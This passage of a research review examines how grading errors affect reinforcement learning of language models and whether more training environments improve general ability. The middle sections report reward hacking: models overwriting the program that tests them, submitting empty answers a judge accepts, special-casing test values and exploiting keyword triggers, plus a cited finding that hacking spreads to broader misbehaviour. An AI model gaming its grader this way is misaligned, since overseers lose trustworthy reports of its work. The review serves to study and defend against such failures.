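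Even the full audit depends heavily on what counts as a mistake. Rajan compared 1,344 passing DeepSWE patches with the reference and found that 542 (40%) behaved differently on a requirement stated in the instruction, close to TestJack's 43.5%. Two models agreed that 47 of these patches were wrong, and a stricter model review confirmed 12, or 0.9% of the 1,344. The comparison suggests that finding differences is easier than deciding which ones are errors, though the two studies used different attempts and Rajan describes the 12 as a lower bound. Neither study used human labels to settle which differences were errors.

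### What an audit can certify

An audit can prove that a grader is faulty by finding one wrong attempt that passes. Sometimes it can prove this before anyone attempts the task. In *SpecGuard*, Biyani and Dvijotham (2026) have a model translate the task description and the tests separately into the proof language Lean, which then checks whether any program could satisfy both. On SWE-bench tasks with deliberately corrupted tests, their system proved a contradiction in 51.1% of cases.

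The proof applies to the translations, and a manual audit found that 52 of 60 were faithful to the originals. A task may still be unsound if the system reports no conflict, because the tests could agree with the description and still accept wrong programs.

To certify that a grader makes no mistakes, an auditor would need to know the right score for every possible attempt. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) built a setting where much of this is possible. Their tasks concern access rules that apply to 124,416 situations, and a program can compute the right decision and the reasons for it in each one. They could therefore calculate that a grader missing one particular rule would get 10.1% of all decisions wrong. The same calculation isn't possible for software patches or business reports, because nobody can list every possible one.

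For most tasks, an audit can establish only how often a particular attacker succeeded under stated conditions. Rajan's success rate rose from 22.4% to 57.8% with a stronger model, then fell to 32.0% when that model could no longer see part of the reference. A useful report therefore states which attacker was used, what it could see, how many attempts it had, and how the auditor confirmed that work the grader had accepted was wrong.

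A grader can also be exploitable even if an audit finds no successful attack. In the audit of science graders, the attacking agent tried once on each of 61 tasks and always failed. If the tasks were a random sample, the same agent might still succeed on up to about 5% of similar ones. Training also involves far more attempts than an audit. A shortcut that appears once in 10,000 attempts would almost never appear in three attacks, but it would be rewarded about 50 times over the 512,000 attempts of even a modest training run.

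## What grading errors do to the trained model

The effect of grading errors on the trained model depends more on whether the model can learn to cause them than on how many the grader makes. A shortcut that earns 50 rewards in half a million attempts may be outweighed by the rewards for correct answers, or it may spread until the model uses it in most of its attempts.

### Random errors weaken the signal

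Suppose a model solves a task with probability *p*. The grader accepts a share *T* of correct attempts and a share *F* of wrong ones, whatever the particular answer. Then

expected reward = *pT* + (1 − *p*)*F* = *F* + *p*(*T* − *F*)

A better model gets a higher expected reward as long as the grader accepts correct attempts more often than wrong ones. With a perfect grader, raising the share of correct attempts from 0.2 to 0.3 adds 0.1 to the expected reward. With a grader that accepts 95% of correct attempts and 10% of wrong ones, the same improvement adds only 0.085, raising the reward from 0.27 to 0.355. If the grader accepted 50% of correct attempts and 60% of wrong ones, the improvement would lower the reward from 0.58 to 0.57, and training would make the model worse.

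Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) show in *Rate or Fate?* that, in large GRPO groups, the average advantage of a correct rollout exceeds that of a wrong one by (*T* − *F*) / σ, where *T* and *F* are the shares of correct and wrong rollouts that the grader rewards and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. On a task that the model solves 20% of the time, a grader with *T* = 95% and *F* = 10% gives a difference of 1.9, compared with 2.5 for a perfect grader. On a task that it solves 2% of the time, the difference is 2.6 instead of 7.1. Wrong rollouts receive 84% of the rewards on the harder task, but each correct rollout is still 9.5 times as likely to be rewarded as a wrong one, so training still makes correct rollouts more likely, only more slowly than with a perfect grader.

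In their equations, the chance of a wrong answer shrinks toward zero whenever *T* exceeds *F*, and noise affects only how quickly it shrinks. If the training algorithm penalises the model for drifting from an earlier copy, accuracy instead settles at a level that depends on *T* − *F*, so noise lowers the final accuracy as well.

Rad and colleagues tested the theory by training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 10,000 Python problems and changing the test verdicts at random. The model solved 12.8% of the held-out problems before training. Each result is an average over five runs of 1,410 steps.

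| Correct attempts accepted (*T*) | Wrong attempts accepted (*F*) | *T* − *F* | Held-out problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 90% | 20% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 30% | 0% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 100% | 70% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 50% | 60% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The direction of learning follows the sign of *T* − *F*, as predicted. But all the noisy runs finished below the clean one, and Rad and colleagues do not settle whether more training would have closed the gap.

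False positives also did more harm than false negatives at the same *T* − *F*, partly because they leave a smaller gap between the average advantages of correct and wrong rollouts. With groups of eight rollouts and a problem that the model solves 13% of the time, the gap is about 0.75 if the grader rejects 70% of correct attempts and about 0.60 if it accepts 70% of wrong ones.

Researchers often cite *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* as evidence that training tolerates 15% noise. Its revised version reports results for Qwen3 8B on MBPP, a set of short Python problems. The average test score stayed within 1 percentage point of the clean run's 0.890 at every tested noise rate up to 20%, and within about 2 points at 30%. These differences are smaller than the uncertainty, and at 20% noise the 95% interval for the difference runs from 2.9 points worse to 1.8 points better.

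The noise in this experiment was also a mild kind, because it reversed the verdicts on all rollouts in a group at once. This changes the sign of every advantage but not its size. If it happens to a share *e* of groups, the average signal is (1 − 2*e*) times the correct one, or 60% of it at a noise rate of 20%. Reversing the verdicts on individual rollouts, which scrambles the comparisons within a group, did more damage. Without noise, the model's best score was 0.900. At 10% noise, it was 0.891 with whole-group reversals and 0.864 with individual reversals, although the last figure comes from only two runs.

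Models also differ in how much grading error they tolerate. *Checking the Checkers* cites an experiment in which a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 72.0% on the mathematics test MATH-500 with the rewards reversed on 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% without noise. Llama 3.1 8B collapsed when 30% were reversed, even though *T* − *F* was still 0.4.

Some of the evidence that training tolerates grading errors may come from tests the models had already seen. Random rewards, which carry no information about which answers are correct, raised the MATH-500 score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. When researchers showed this model 60% of each problem, it could complete 54.6% of the problems from memory, while a Llama model could complete 3.8%. Researchers still disagree about how much of the gain memorisation explains, but results from this model on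 this test are weak evidence that grading errors are harmless.

### When the grader accepts the same wrong answer every time

The formula treats *F* as fixed. If a grader always accepts one particular wrong answer, *F* depends on how often the model gives that answer, and training can change this frequency.

Suppose 5% of a model's attempts at the leap-day bug are correct repairs, 10% are patches that handle only 2024, and 85% fail the test. The test accepts every attempt of the first two kinds, so *T* is 1 and *F* is 10/95, or about 0.11. *T* − *F* is therefore 0.89, which makes the grader look excellent. But the 2024 patches receive the same reward as the correct repairs, so training makes both more common and failures rarer. Once the failures are gone, every wrong attempt is a 2024 patch, so *F* is 1 and the test no longer separates wrong attempts from correct ones.

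Training may even favor the wrong patch over the correct one. Rad and colleagues show that when several kinds of answer earn the same reward, GRPO in their simplified model converges on the kind that was most common at the start. They apply this to different correct solutions, but the algorithm receives only rewards, so the same reasoning covers a wrong solution that passes the grader. In the example, it would converge on the 2024 patch.

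Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied such errors in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, using sums like 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. An exact checker can grade these, so they could introduce one error at a time and still measure true accuracy. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps. With the exact checker, accuracy rose from about 20% to about 90%.

| Planted error | Effect on true accuracy |
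|---|---|
| Makes random mistakes | Slower learning, usually to a similar final level |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | Slower learning, while the model changes its format |
| Rejects correct answers in English | A longer delay |
| Accepts answers close to the correct one | Plateau below the clean result |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Plateau below the clean result |
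| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Collapse to almost zero |

A model can learn to avoid a systematic false negative and still solve the task. When the grader rejected English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to write text that the language detector misclassified. Both then improved at arithmetic. False positives remove the incentive to improve, because wrong answers are rewarded too. When the grader accepted near misses, almost every rollout was earning a reward by about step 50, so the rollouts within nearly every group received the same reward and learning stalled.

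The two keywords affected accuracy differently because they changed the model's answers in different ways. The model mostly added "Certainly" to sound calculations, whereas "python" led it to write code and then invent the code's output. *Checking the Checkers* reports final accuracy of 85.6% with clean rewards, 64.3% with "Certainly" and 0.6% with "python".

Egashira and colleagues predict such outcomes by averaging the advantages that the exact checker would have given to all rollouts containing a trigger. If this average is negative and the trigger is common at the start, training tends to collapse. If it is positive, training tends to plateau. A rare trigger with a negative average usually dies out, because the rewards for correct answers favour rollouts without it.

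The initial rate of grading errors did not reliably predict how much they harmed the trained model. Accepting near misses on only one side of the correct answer covers half as many wrong answers as accepting them on both sides. But it led to worse results, especially for OLMo, probably because it pushed the model to err consistently in one direction.

Graders with unplanned errors can fail in the same way. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, a 4-billion-parameter judge predicted whether programs would pass their tests. The trained model's real test score peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652, while the judge's rewards kept rising. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the score reached 0.871. Each result comes from a single run. In an experiment described in *Checking the Checkers*, training against a pass-or-fail judge collapsed in five of ten runs on mathematics. In most cases, the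 model learned within about 170 steps to submit empty answers, which the judge accepted.

### An experiment with ordinary weak tests

Most test suites are weak by accident, and planted errors don't show how much harm that weakness does. Zhang measured the harm in a preregistered study in July 2026, fixing the main questions and thresholds before collecting the data.

Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 MBPP problems in ten runs of 400 steps each. Five runs used the original tests for rewards, about three per problem, and five used extra tests from a later project, about 105 per problem. Both sets of runs used the same random seeds and amount of computation. Zhang then scored all the resulting models on 292 other problems with extra tests.

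The models trained on strong tests scored 0.20 percentage points higher, with a one-sided 95% upper bound of 0.75 points. Zhang had decided in advance to count any loss below 1.5 points as small. However, training raised scores by only 2.3 to 2.9 points on MBPP and 1.6 to 1.7 points on the other benchmark, HumanEval+. The study therefore rules out a large loss in absolute terms, but it doesn't rule out a loss of 0.75 points, which would be at least a quarter of the gain from training.

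The weak tests inflated the scores during training by 8.37 points. About 15% of the programs they rewarded failed the extra tests. Zhang audited all 2,821 of these and judged 47.6% to be truly wrong, with a 95% interval of 36% to 61%. Most of the others failed because of faults in the extra tests, invalid inputs or differences in convention. A fairly small share of the rewards, about 7%, therefore went to wrong code.

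The model did not learn to exploit the grading errors. The share of rewarded programs that failed the extra tests was 14.5% in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, with no clear trend. In about 12% of the groups with at least one accepted program, every accepted program failed the extra tests, so training reinforced only suspect code in those groups. Such groups did not become more common either.

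Zhang concludes, partly from samples of untrained models, that the weak tests rewarded mistakes the models already made and did not teach new ones. On 9 of 11 problems with persistent leaks, the characteristic wrong output was at least as common among the wrong programs that passed the tests from untrained models as among those from trained models. On the problem with the largest leak, the 55 programs that Zhang confirmed as wrong were all different, whereas a learned trick would probably repeat.

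Two other small models, from DeepSeek and Meta, also stayed within the 1.5-point limit. New runs of 800 steps with these models showed no growth in exploitation either. The DeepSeek runs could have detected a modest rise, but the Meta runs would have missed a rise of four points about 63% of the time. On the most exposed problems, the held-out ones whose original tests leaked, strong-test training did 1.6 points better for the Qwen model but 1.4 points worse for the DeepSeek model.

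Four hundred training steps are enough to reveal an easy exploit, since the models that learned to submit empty answers did so in fewer than 200. Zhang's result is good evidence that models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters don't easily learn to exploit ordinary gaps in short test suites. It is much weaker evidence about larger models, which may be able to exploit flaws that small ones can't. The tasks also let the model act only on its own short program, whereas a software agent can read files, run commands and sometimes access the grader.

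### Learning to hack the grader

Several experiments in *Checking the Checkers* gave models that kind of access. Khalifa and colleagues let models overwrite the program that tested their work. Of eight models trained only by reinforcement learning, two learned to overwrite it, and their real performance stopped improving.

Khalifa and colleagues also had six models imitate worked examples before reinforcement learning. Only 1.2% of the examples contained hacking, but two models began to hack within 100 steps, and their real performance collapsed. At its peak, hacking appeared in 80–90% of rollouts. The other four models, including Llama 3.1 8B, hacked little or not at all.

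This is a concern for any laboratory that starts with imitation and continues with reinforcement learning, because accepted attempts in public training sets already include wrong fixes. Most of the wrong fixes Rajan found are probably honest mistakes, but some don't look that way. One patch contained a special case for the value the test checks, and another detected the test's random numbers and returned answers from a prepared table.

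Hacking can also fail at first and succeed later. In an experiment by Wu and Tang, Phi-4-mini's early attempts to alter the grader failed, and the model stopped making them for a while before finding a version that worked. It ended up hacking in 99.9% of rollouts and solving 1.2% of the programming problems. This happened most readily when rewards for honest solutions were scarce, so tasks that are far too hard for a model may waste computation and also encourage hacking.

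A model can learn to exploit a grader without having access to it. Helff and colleagues trained models on logic puzzles that ask for a general rule, but the checker tested only whether the answer labelled the given examples correctly. The models learned to list the labels without finding a rule, and one did so on up to 74% of hard tasks. The checker's score began to diverge from real performance at about step 250.

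Learning to hack may also affect a model's behaviour elsewhere. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that models that had learned to hack in production coding environments went on to misbehave more broadly. Rajan and Zhang both cite this result as a reason to care about faulty graders. According to Zhang, the spread depends on the behaviour having the meaning of cheating. An honest attempt that happens to pass weak tests lacks that meaning, so it may not have the same effect, though Zhang did not test this.

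Two graders with equal error rates might produce very different models. For example, training with one might make a model slightly overconfident in its code, while training with the other might teach it to deceive whoever checks its work.

Removing the reward for hacking may not remove what the model has learned. Zhang describes an experiment by Beigi and colleagues in which training with a correct reward reduced the rate of hacking to 3%, but the model kept the ability to hack. A low rate of hacking after such training is therefore weak evidence about what the model would do with a new, faulty grader.

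### Remedies during training

If the error rates are known, subtracting *F* from each reward and dividing by *T* − *F* gives the right reward on average. GRPO's normalisation within each group would cancel this correction, so developers have to apply it after that step. With real graders, such methods gained 1.2 to 2.8 points in one study that *Checking the Checkers* reviews and up to 6.7 points in another. They failed when the answer key contained the model's own typical mistakes, because the grading errors then depended on the particular answer. Nobody has tested them against a false positive that the model can exploit.

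Using a second grader to recheck rejected answers works well against false negatives. In one method, a model with 1.5 billion parameters rechecks every answer that a rule-based checker rejects. This raised scores by 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step 6% longer. The model can't catch wrong answers that the checker accepted, and it may accept some that the checker rejected.

Egashira and colleagues alternated between the faulty grader and the exact one to counter exploitable false positives. When they used the exact grader on one step in ten, most of the runs that had plateaued were only delayed. Preventing the "python" collapse required the exact grader on every second step. The models usually kept producing the trigger but learned to combine it with correct reasoning. The faulty grader then accepted every answer and gave no useful signal, so the models learned only from the exact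 grader. One step in ten is still a lot of grading for tasks that only an expensive judge or a person can grade reliably.

Another approach is to repair the judge. In the experiment with empty answers, training the judge further on inputs it had wrongly accepted reduced its false positives from an average of 655 per run to 42, and prevented all eight collapses seen across two sets of problems. A new search still found inputs that the repaired judge wrongly accepted 9% to 31% of the time.

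Wu and Tang identified a pattern in the model's internal activity that accompanied shortcuts, and reduced the advantage of rollouts in which the pattern was strong. Hacking fell from 99.9% of rollouts to 24.9%, and the share of problems solved rose from 1.2% to 12.0%. But a model that hacks a quarter of the time is still unusable for most purposes. The method also requires access to the model's internals, and Wu and Tang tested it on only one exploit.

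Removing the cause often takes less work. Khalifa and colleagues found that choosing imitation examples by whether they actually succeeded, rather than by the grader's score, prevented models from inheriting the hacking. In Zhang's study, fixing the tests for 18 of the 250 problems would have removed about half the false positives, and checking sampled solutions before training was enough to find most of the leaks.

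There is still little evidence that defences against exploitable errors work. *Checking the Checkers* found only seven studies that tested such a defence during reinforcement learning, each on one task or a few models. None of the remedies it reviews has worked against random, systematic and exploitable errors at once.

### Honest mistakes and deliberate gaming

The rate of lucky mistakes stayed constant in Zhang's study, while deliberate hacks took over in the hacking experiments, probably because the hacks could be reused on more tasks. Intention can't explain the difference, because GRPO gives a lucky mistake and a deliberate hack the same reward. A wrong program that passes the tests for one MBPP problem is useless on the next, so its rewards don't add up across problems. But a way to alter the tests, or a kind of answer that a judge always accepts, works on every task, and each success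 makes it more likely on all the others. An error that is almost absent at first can therefore do more damage than one that stays at 7%.

By this reasoning, missing tests for particular cases are less dangerous than flaws shared by a whole collection of environments, such as a grader that the agent can edit or a judge with a consistent weakness.

Both kinds of evidence have gaps. Most of the hacking experiments used graders that researchers had deliberately left exploitable or filled with errors. They show that models can learn to hack, and how fast, but not how often it happens in well-isolated environments. Zhang's tests were real, but the models were tiny and the tasks were short. Of the 46 studies in *Checking the Checkers* that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, and few trained one with more than 32 billion parameters. The review found no study of how graders for agents affect training,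 although agent tasks give a capable model the most ways to interfere with grading.

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training from human feedback, spoke of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, Forbes Australia reported that month. The worry is that training rewards models for high scores rather than for actually helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. The experiments support this mechanism, since models with exploitable graders did learn to pursue the score at the expense of the task. They don't test whether this would lead to a takeover, which also depends on how capable the models are and what they have access to.

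Several results support the view that the problem is manageable. Six of Khalifa and colleagues' eight models never learned to hack their graders without bad examples. Ordinary errors mostly slowed learning, and the worst leaks were concentrated in a few tasks that a simple check could find. Occasional grading by a trusted source prevented most lasting damage. A laboratory that isolates its graders, filters its examples and regularly compares rewards with real success would catch much of what went wrong in these experiments.

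That argument depends on having a trusted source to compare with. It is strong for arithmetic and for code with thorough tests, but much weaker for long reports, research and other open-ended work, where the only available grader may be a model that makes the same mistakes as the model being trained.

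## Whether more environments give more general ability

A builder who has started with the date library can get more training material by having the model try to fix each bug more times, planting more bugs in the library, or adding other libraries. The first two are usually cheaper, but they may teach the model only about that library. In *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, He, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured separately the effects of adding attempts, tasks (here, bugs) and environments (here, libraries).

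### Attempts, tasks and environments

They trained Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, mostly with GRPO and sometimes with PPO. The four main domains were mathematics with a Python tool, software repair, websites and simulated apps. Smaller experiments added web search and two other models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. The software tests use repositories that don't appear in training, and some app tests require an app the model has never used. The website tests use new tasks on the same five sites as training, so they provide weaker evidence of transfer.

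In the mathematics domain, the number of environments ranged from 8 to 256, the number of tasks from 320 to 10,240, and the number of rollouts per task-environment pair from 1 to 32. Each experiment varied one quantity and fixed the other two. The runs that varied environments or tasks all used the same total number of rollouts and updates, so adding either did not add training. Adding rollouts per pair increased computation.

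The measure of performance is a loss, the negative natural logarithm of the success rate. A success rate of 30% gives a loss of 1.20, and 60% gives 0.51. Leaving aside an interaction term, the fitted formula for the 8-billion-parameter model is

loss = *L* + *a* / *E*^0.41 + *b* / *T*^0.26 + *c* / *R*^0.11

where *E* is the number of environments, *T* the number of tasks, *R* the number of rollouts, and the other letters are constants. Doubling the environments multiplies their term by 2^−0.41, or 0.75, so the term falls by about 25%. Doubling the tasks lowers the task term by about 16%, and doubling the rollouts lowers the rollout term by about 7%. These percentages don't apply to the whole loss. If a term is already small, shrinking it further hardly helps, whatever its exponent.

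The number of environments had the largest exponent and the number of rollouts the smallest in all 21 combinations of model, algorithm and domain. With few environments, adding tasks brought almost no improvement. He et al. claim only that the order of the exponents is general, not their values.

Some of the paper's success rates are hard to reconcile with its exponents. In the run used to choose the fixed quantities, going from 64 to 256 environments raised success from 28.1% to 31.2%, but the slopes reported for that range imply a rise to about 47%. In the same run, quadrupling the tasks to 10,240 added 3.0 percentage points, about as much as quadrupling the environments, and going from 2 to 8 rollouts added 5.2.

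A later test supports the proposed order. With the same total budget, a 14-billion-parameter model solved 51.3% of problems when the budget was weighted towards environments and tasks, and 42.9% when nearly all of it went to rollouts. But the second allocation is extreme, so this result doesn't establish the exact exponents.

### New worlds count for more than new interfaces

Two environments can differ in several ways, and the kind of difference matters.

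| What is new | Example | Exponent |
|---|---|---|
| The world | A different repository, app or website | 0.44 |
| The interface | The same repository, but the test program reports results in another format | 0.28 |
| Only the content | The same repository and interface, with a new random seed or starting state | 0.07 |

The exponent of 0.41 comes from mathematics, where the only world is a Python server. It therefore measures how much new interfaces help, such as a server that keeps variables between calls and one that discards them. In the other domains, new interfaces helped about as much as new tasks.

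In a comparison that doesn't depend on a fitted curve, He and colleagues kept the number of software environments at 64 and the amount of training constant, but varied how many repositories the environments came from. The model solved 18.0% of tasks in unseen repositories after training on 64 versions of one repository, and 26.1% after training on eight versions of each of eight repositories. The same change raised success on apps from 28.1% to 36.5%.

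The software gains shrank with each doubling of the number of repositories, from 4.4 points to 2.8 and then 0.9. Having fewer versions of each repository may explain part of the slowdown. The experiment used at most eight worlds, so it can't show what hundreds would add, and He and colleagues don't extrapolate that far.

### How much of the training data can be synthetic

They also replaced real training data with synthetic data while keeping the total constant. Replacing some of the data improved performance, but replacing too much lowered it. Success fell 5% below the all-real result when the ratio of synthetic to real data reached 9.4 for environments, 3.4 for tasks and 1.4 for trajectories (recorded attempts). The figure for tasks is doubtful, because another of their tables shows success falling back to the all-real level only at a ratio of 4.0, and it should reach that level before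 falling 5% below it.

Their explanation is that reality constrains some kinds of data more than others. When an environment is written in code, an interpreter runs that code at every step the agent takes, which exposes many faults. A synthetic task only has to be checkable, so it may be much easier or stranger than real tasks. A trajectory sampled from the model repeats the model's own habits.

The paper calls these ratios "collapse" points. Training past them is worse than training on the same amount of real data, but it may still be useful because that much real data may not exist. Wang and colleagues, for example, improved their models by training only on Agent World Model's synthetic applications.

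### Other experiments on the number of environments

Zeng and colleagues tested the effect of variety by training four models on sets of 1, 4, 16 and 256 of their handwritten reasoning environments, each set containing the smaller ones. They then tested the models on 2,500 problems from 50 other environments. Every model did better when trained on more environments. A single environment can already generate unlimited problems, so the improvement must come from variety. However, the test environments came from the same collection of 400 as the training ones, with the same authors and a similar format.

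Wang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on their applications and tested it on tests from outside their collection. Training on 10 applications made the model much worse, probably because it adapted too closely to them. Training on 100 improved it a lot, and training on 526 improved it further. Chae and colleagues also report that their web agents improved as the number of cloned sites grew.

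Fu and colleagues found that scores on SWE-bench Verified rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of training steps, so each doubling of steps added a similar number of points. None of their four curves levelled off. But they trained by imitation, and they measured the effect of more training, not of more environments.

Their comparison of sources is more relevant. With the SWE-agent tools, a 32-billion-parameter model scored 62.4% after training on their collection and 50.2% after training on SWE-rebench. Training on both gave 61.4%, and the same combination raised a 72-billion-parameter model's score from 66.0% to 68.0%. These small changes, each based on two test runs, suggest that adding a second collection may do little once a model has trained on a good one.

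*Beyond Simply Environment Scaling* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence against simply adding environments. The researchers assembled 200 environments that require the model to interpret images, then trained on different numbers of them with a fixed amount of computation. Performance rose and fell as the number grew. They also developed a method for choosing a smaller set and tested the resulting models on held-out environments. Single-turn scores are success rates, and multi-turn scores are normalised rewards.

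| Training environments | 4B model, single-turn | 4B model, multi-turn | 8B model, single-turn | 8B model, multi-turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.8 | 9.5 | 16.3 | 11.2 |
| All 200 | 17.6 | 8.3 | 19.6 | 12.5 |
| 30 chosen at random within categories | 17.9 | 7.1 | 20.8 | 9.5 |
| 30 chosen by ability | 21.0 | 12.2 | 23.2 | 17.0 |

To choose environments by ability, Zhu and colleagues collected 40 attempts per environment and had GPT-5 break them into small steps, such as identifying the position of a target. This gave 72 core abilities. Their method then adds one environment at a time, favouring those that cover new abilities and avoiding those that duplicate or conflict with earlier choices. Leaving out the check for conflicts lowered the 4-billion-parameter model's multi-turn score from 12.2 to 6.8.

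Because the training budget was fixed, each of the 200 environments got less than a sixth of the training that each of the 30 received. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the model may not have been fully trained on some of them. Their result shows that the choice of environments can matter more than the number when computation is limited, but the full set might do better with a larger budget.

### Training on many kinds of task at once

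Environments can conflict because training on any of them changes the same weights. Each environment produces a gradient, the direction in which a small change to the weights would most increase its reward. If the gradients from two environments point in similar directions, training on one also improves performance on the other, but if they point in opposite directions, it makes performance on the other worse.

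To measure how much joint training lowered scores, Zhu and colleagues trained one model per environment and compared their average score with that of a single model trained on all the environments. When the environments described everything in text, the average was 70.4 with separate training and 69.5 with joint training. When the same environments used images, the averages were 48.4 and 43.2, and the gradients conflicted more strongly. The rules of the tasks were the same in both versions, so the conflict depended partly on whether the model received text or images.

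Environments also differ in how fast a model learns them. The model may already succeed on every attempt in an easy environment while still failing every attempt in a hard one, which wastes the rollouts in both. RLVE reduces this waste by adjusting the difficulty of each environment separately. For tasks without adjustable difficulty, the trainer has to change the mixture of tasks instead, and *Open-MOPD* (2026) notes that the mixture can strongly affect the final model.

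Some developers avoid joint training by training separate specialist copies of a model on subjects such as mathematics, code and instruction following, then combining what the copies have learned. Averaging the copies' weights takes no further training, but it can damage abilities. In *Generalizing Agentic Robotics via Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (2026), averaging two robot-control specialists made them worse at tasks with many turns.

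The usual alternative is on-policy distillation. The combined model (the student) attempts a task, and the specialist for that kind of task (the teacher) calculates the probability it would have given each token in the attempt. Training then moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's. This gives the student feedback on every token instead of a single reward for the whole rollout.

Two technical reports from November 2026 explain why their developers chose this method. The *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* (2026) says that joint reinforcement learning has to reconcile competing updates, while training on one domain after another may make the result depend on the order. The developers therefore trained four specialists, for code, mathematics, knowledge and instruction following. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) says that it was difficult to get good results across domains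 with joint reinforcement learning. KMed's distillation stage used 51,200 rollouts (100 steps of 512 prompts, with one rollout per prompt), about 1% of the number used for R1-Zero. This count excludes the rollouts used to train the specialists.

Distillation can preserve most of what the specialists learned. *Branch and Consolidate* (2026) combined six specialists into a student that kept 97.0% of their average gain, compared with 79.8% for the best earlier method. The student started from the specialists' merged weights and was then trained on problems that they solved but it did not. The method requires all the specialists to come from the same model.

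Joint reinforcement learning sometimes does better than distillation. In the robotics experiment, it reached 46.4% on a set of kitchen tasks, against 44.8% for distillation. Distillation did better on tabletop tasks, where the specialist was much stronger, and averaged 2.8 points higher over both sets. A student that only imitates its teachers also tends to stop near their level, as *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026) reports for four kinds of reasoning puzzle. The specialists averaged 44.7, and joint reinforcement learning eventually reached 47.7. A third method combined reward and distillation by keeping the rewards and strengthening the part of each update that agreed with the specialist's training, and it reached 58.8.

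### Transfer to unfamiliar tasks and tools

A model can improve on new environments while learning only fairly narrow skills. Wang and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model improved from 26.4% to 33.5% on τ²-bench, which tests conversations with customers, and from 6.7% to 11.2% on MCP-Universe, a set of tasks with real online tools. But on BFCLv3, its score rose by 26.7 points on tasks that need few tool calls and by only 1.1 points on those that need many. Its score for recognising when no tool applied fell from 76.4 to 70.8. Wang and colleagues suggest that their reward, which penalises replies without a properly formed tool call, discouraged the model from declining to use a tool.

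A score on one benchmark is a poor guide to general ability. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on EnvScaler, another set of synthetic applications, scored 39.4% on τ²-bench, higher than Wang and colleagues' model. But on BFCLv3 it scored 36.8, far below its 53.8 before that training. Wang and colleagues think EnvScaler's tasks may overlap with those in τ²-bench.

Training on software repair seems to help with some other subjects. Fu and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter model rose from 58.0 to 66.2 on the mathematics test MATH-500 and from 18.5 to 23.3 on SciBench, a set of science problems. Its score on TriviaQA, which tests factual recall, rose by only 1.4 points. This fits the idea that practice improves reasoning more than knowledge. But the baseline model had only been pretrained, and imitating a stronger model's successful attempts might have raised its scores on almost any subject.

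Less realistic environments can transfer better than realistic ones. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026), training on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a grid, helped more with simulated science experiments than training on household tasks did. Environments transferred better when they gave the agent a lot of information to process and required more planning. Adding information to an environment, with no other change, also improved transfer, so the pattern is less likely to be a coincidence.

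The same study found that training a model to imitate examples before reinforcement learning protected the abilities the examples covered but weakened transfer to domains they left out. Having the model reason step by step during training was important for preserving its performance in other domains, though it did not always improve scores on the training domains.

Small details of the training set-up can also matter. Wang and colleagues trained their models to work with only a short window of recent turns. Their 4-billion-parameter model scored 22.6% on τ²-bench with this limit. Its score fell to 9.4% when it was given the full conversation, even though that included everything in the window. This was below the untrained model's 15.8%.

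In *Recursive Environment Scaling for General Long-Horizon Agents*, Jing, Jiao and colleagues (2026) changed the environments of existing benchmarks but kept the tasks' goals. For example, an agent that could once open a record directly might have to find a link and prepare an export first. A program checked that each altered task could still be completed. On 105 office tasks, Claude Opus 5's score fell from 86.7% to 28.6%, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's fell from 82.9% to 5.7%.

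Unfamiliarity is only part of the reason, because the altered tasks also take more steps and every agent had a limit of 50 turns. In a sample of 15 altered tasks, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash used all 50 turns on each and solved none. Without the added prerequisites, it solved all 15 in an average of 19 turns. The experiment shows that success on one version of a task doesn't guarantee success on a longer one, but not whether the failures came from poor generalisation or from the turn limit.

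Jing and colleagues also trained three models by imitation. Training on attempts from the altered environments gave scores 7 to 15 points higher on the original benchmarks than training on the same number of attempts from ordinary ones. Making existing environments deeper may therefore be an alternative to building more of them. But the attempts from altered environments probably contained more steps, so part of the benefit could come from the additional text.

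### New abilities or more reliable ones

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or makes it use its existing ones more reliably. They often measure this with pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If the model from before reinforcement learning can solve the same problems as the trained one given enough attempts, the training has only improved reliability.

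*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) defines training as expanding a model's abilities if the model can then solve a problem that it could not have solved before with any number of attempts. Training improves efficiency if the model could already solve the problem but now succeeds more often. Taken literally, the first condition is almost impossible to meet, because a language model normally gives every token some probability and would eventually write any correct answer by chance. Experiments therefore have to limit the number of attempts, *k*, and the result depends partly on that limit.

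*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) supports the view that training mainly improves reliability. Its experiment examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small Qwen model got wrong before training and right afterwards. Given 64 attempts at each, the untrained model solved all 29, with an average success rate of 23.5% per attempt.

This is expected, because GRPO provides no learning signal when every rollout in a group fails. Longer training may achieve more. In the same study, 2,000 more steps raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8% by a lenient measure, which the study interprets as a modest improvement in reasoning as well as better formatting.

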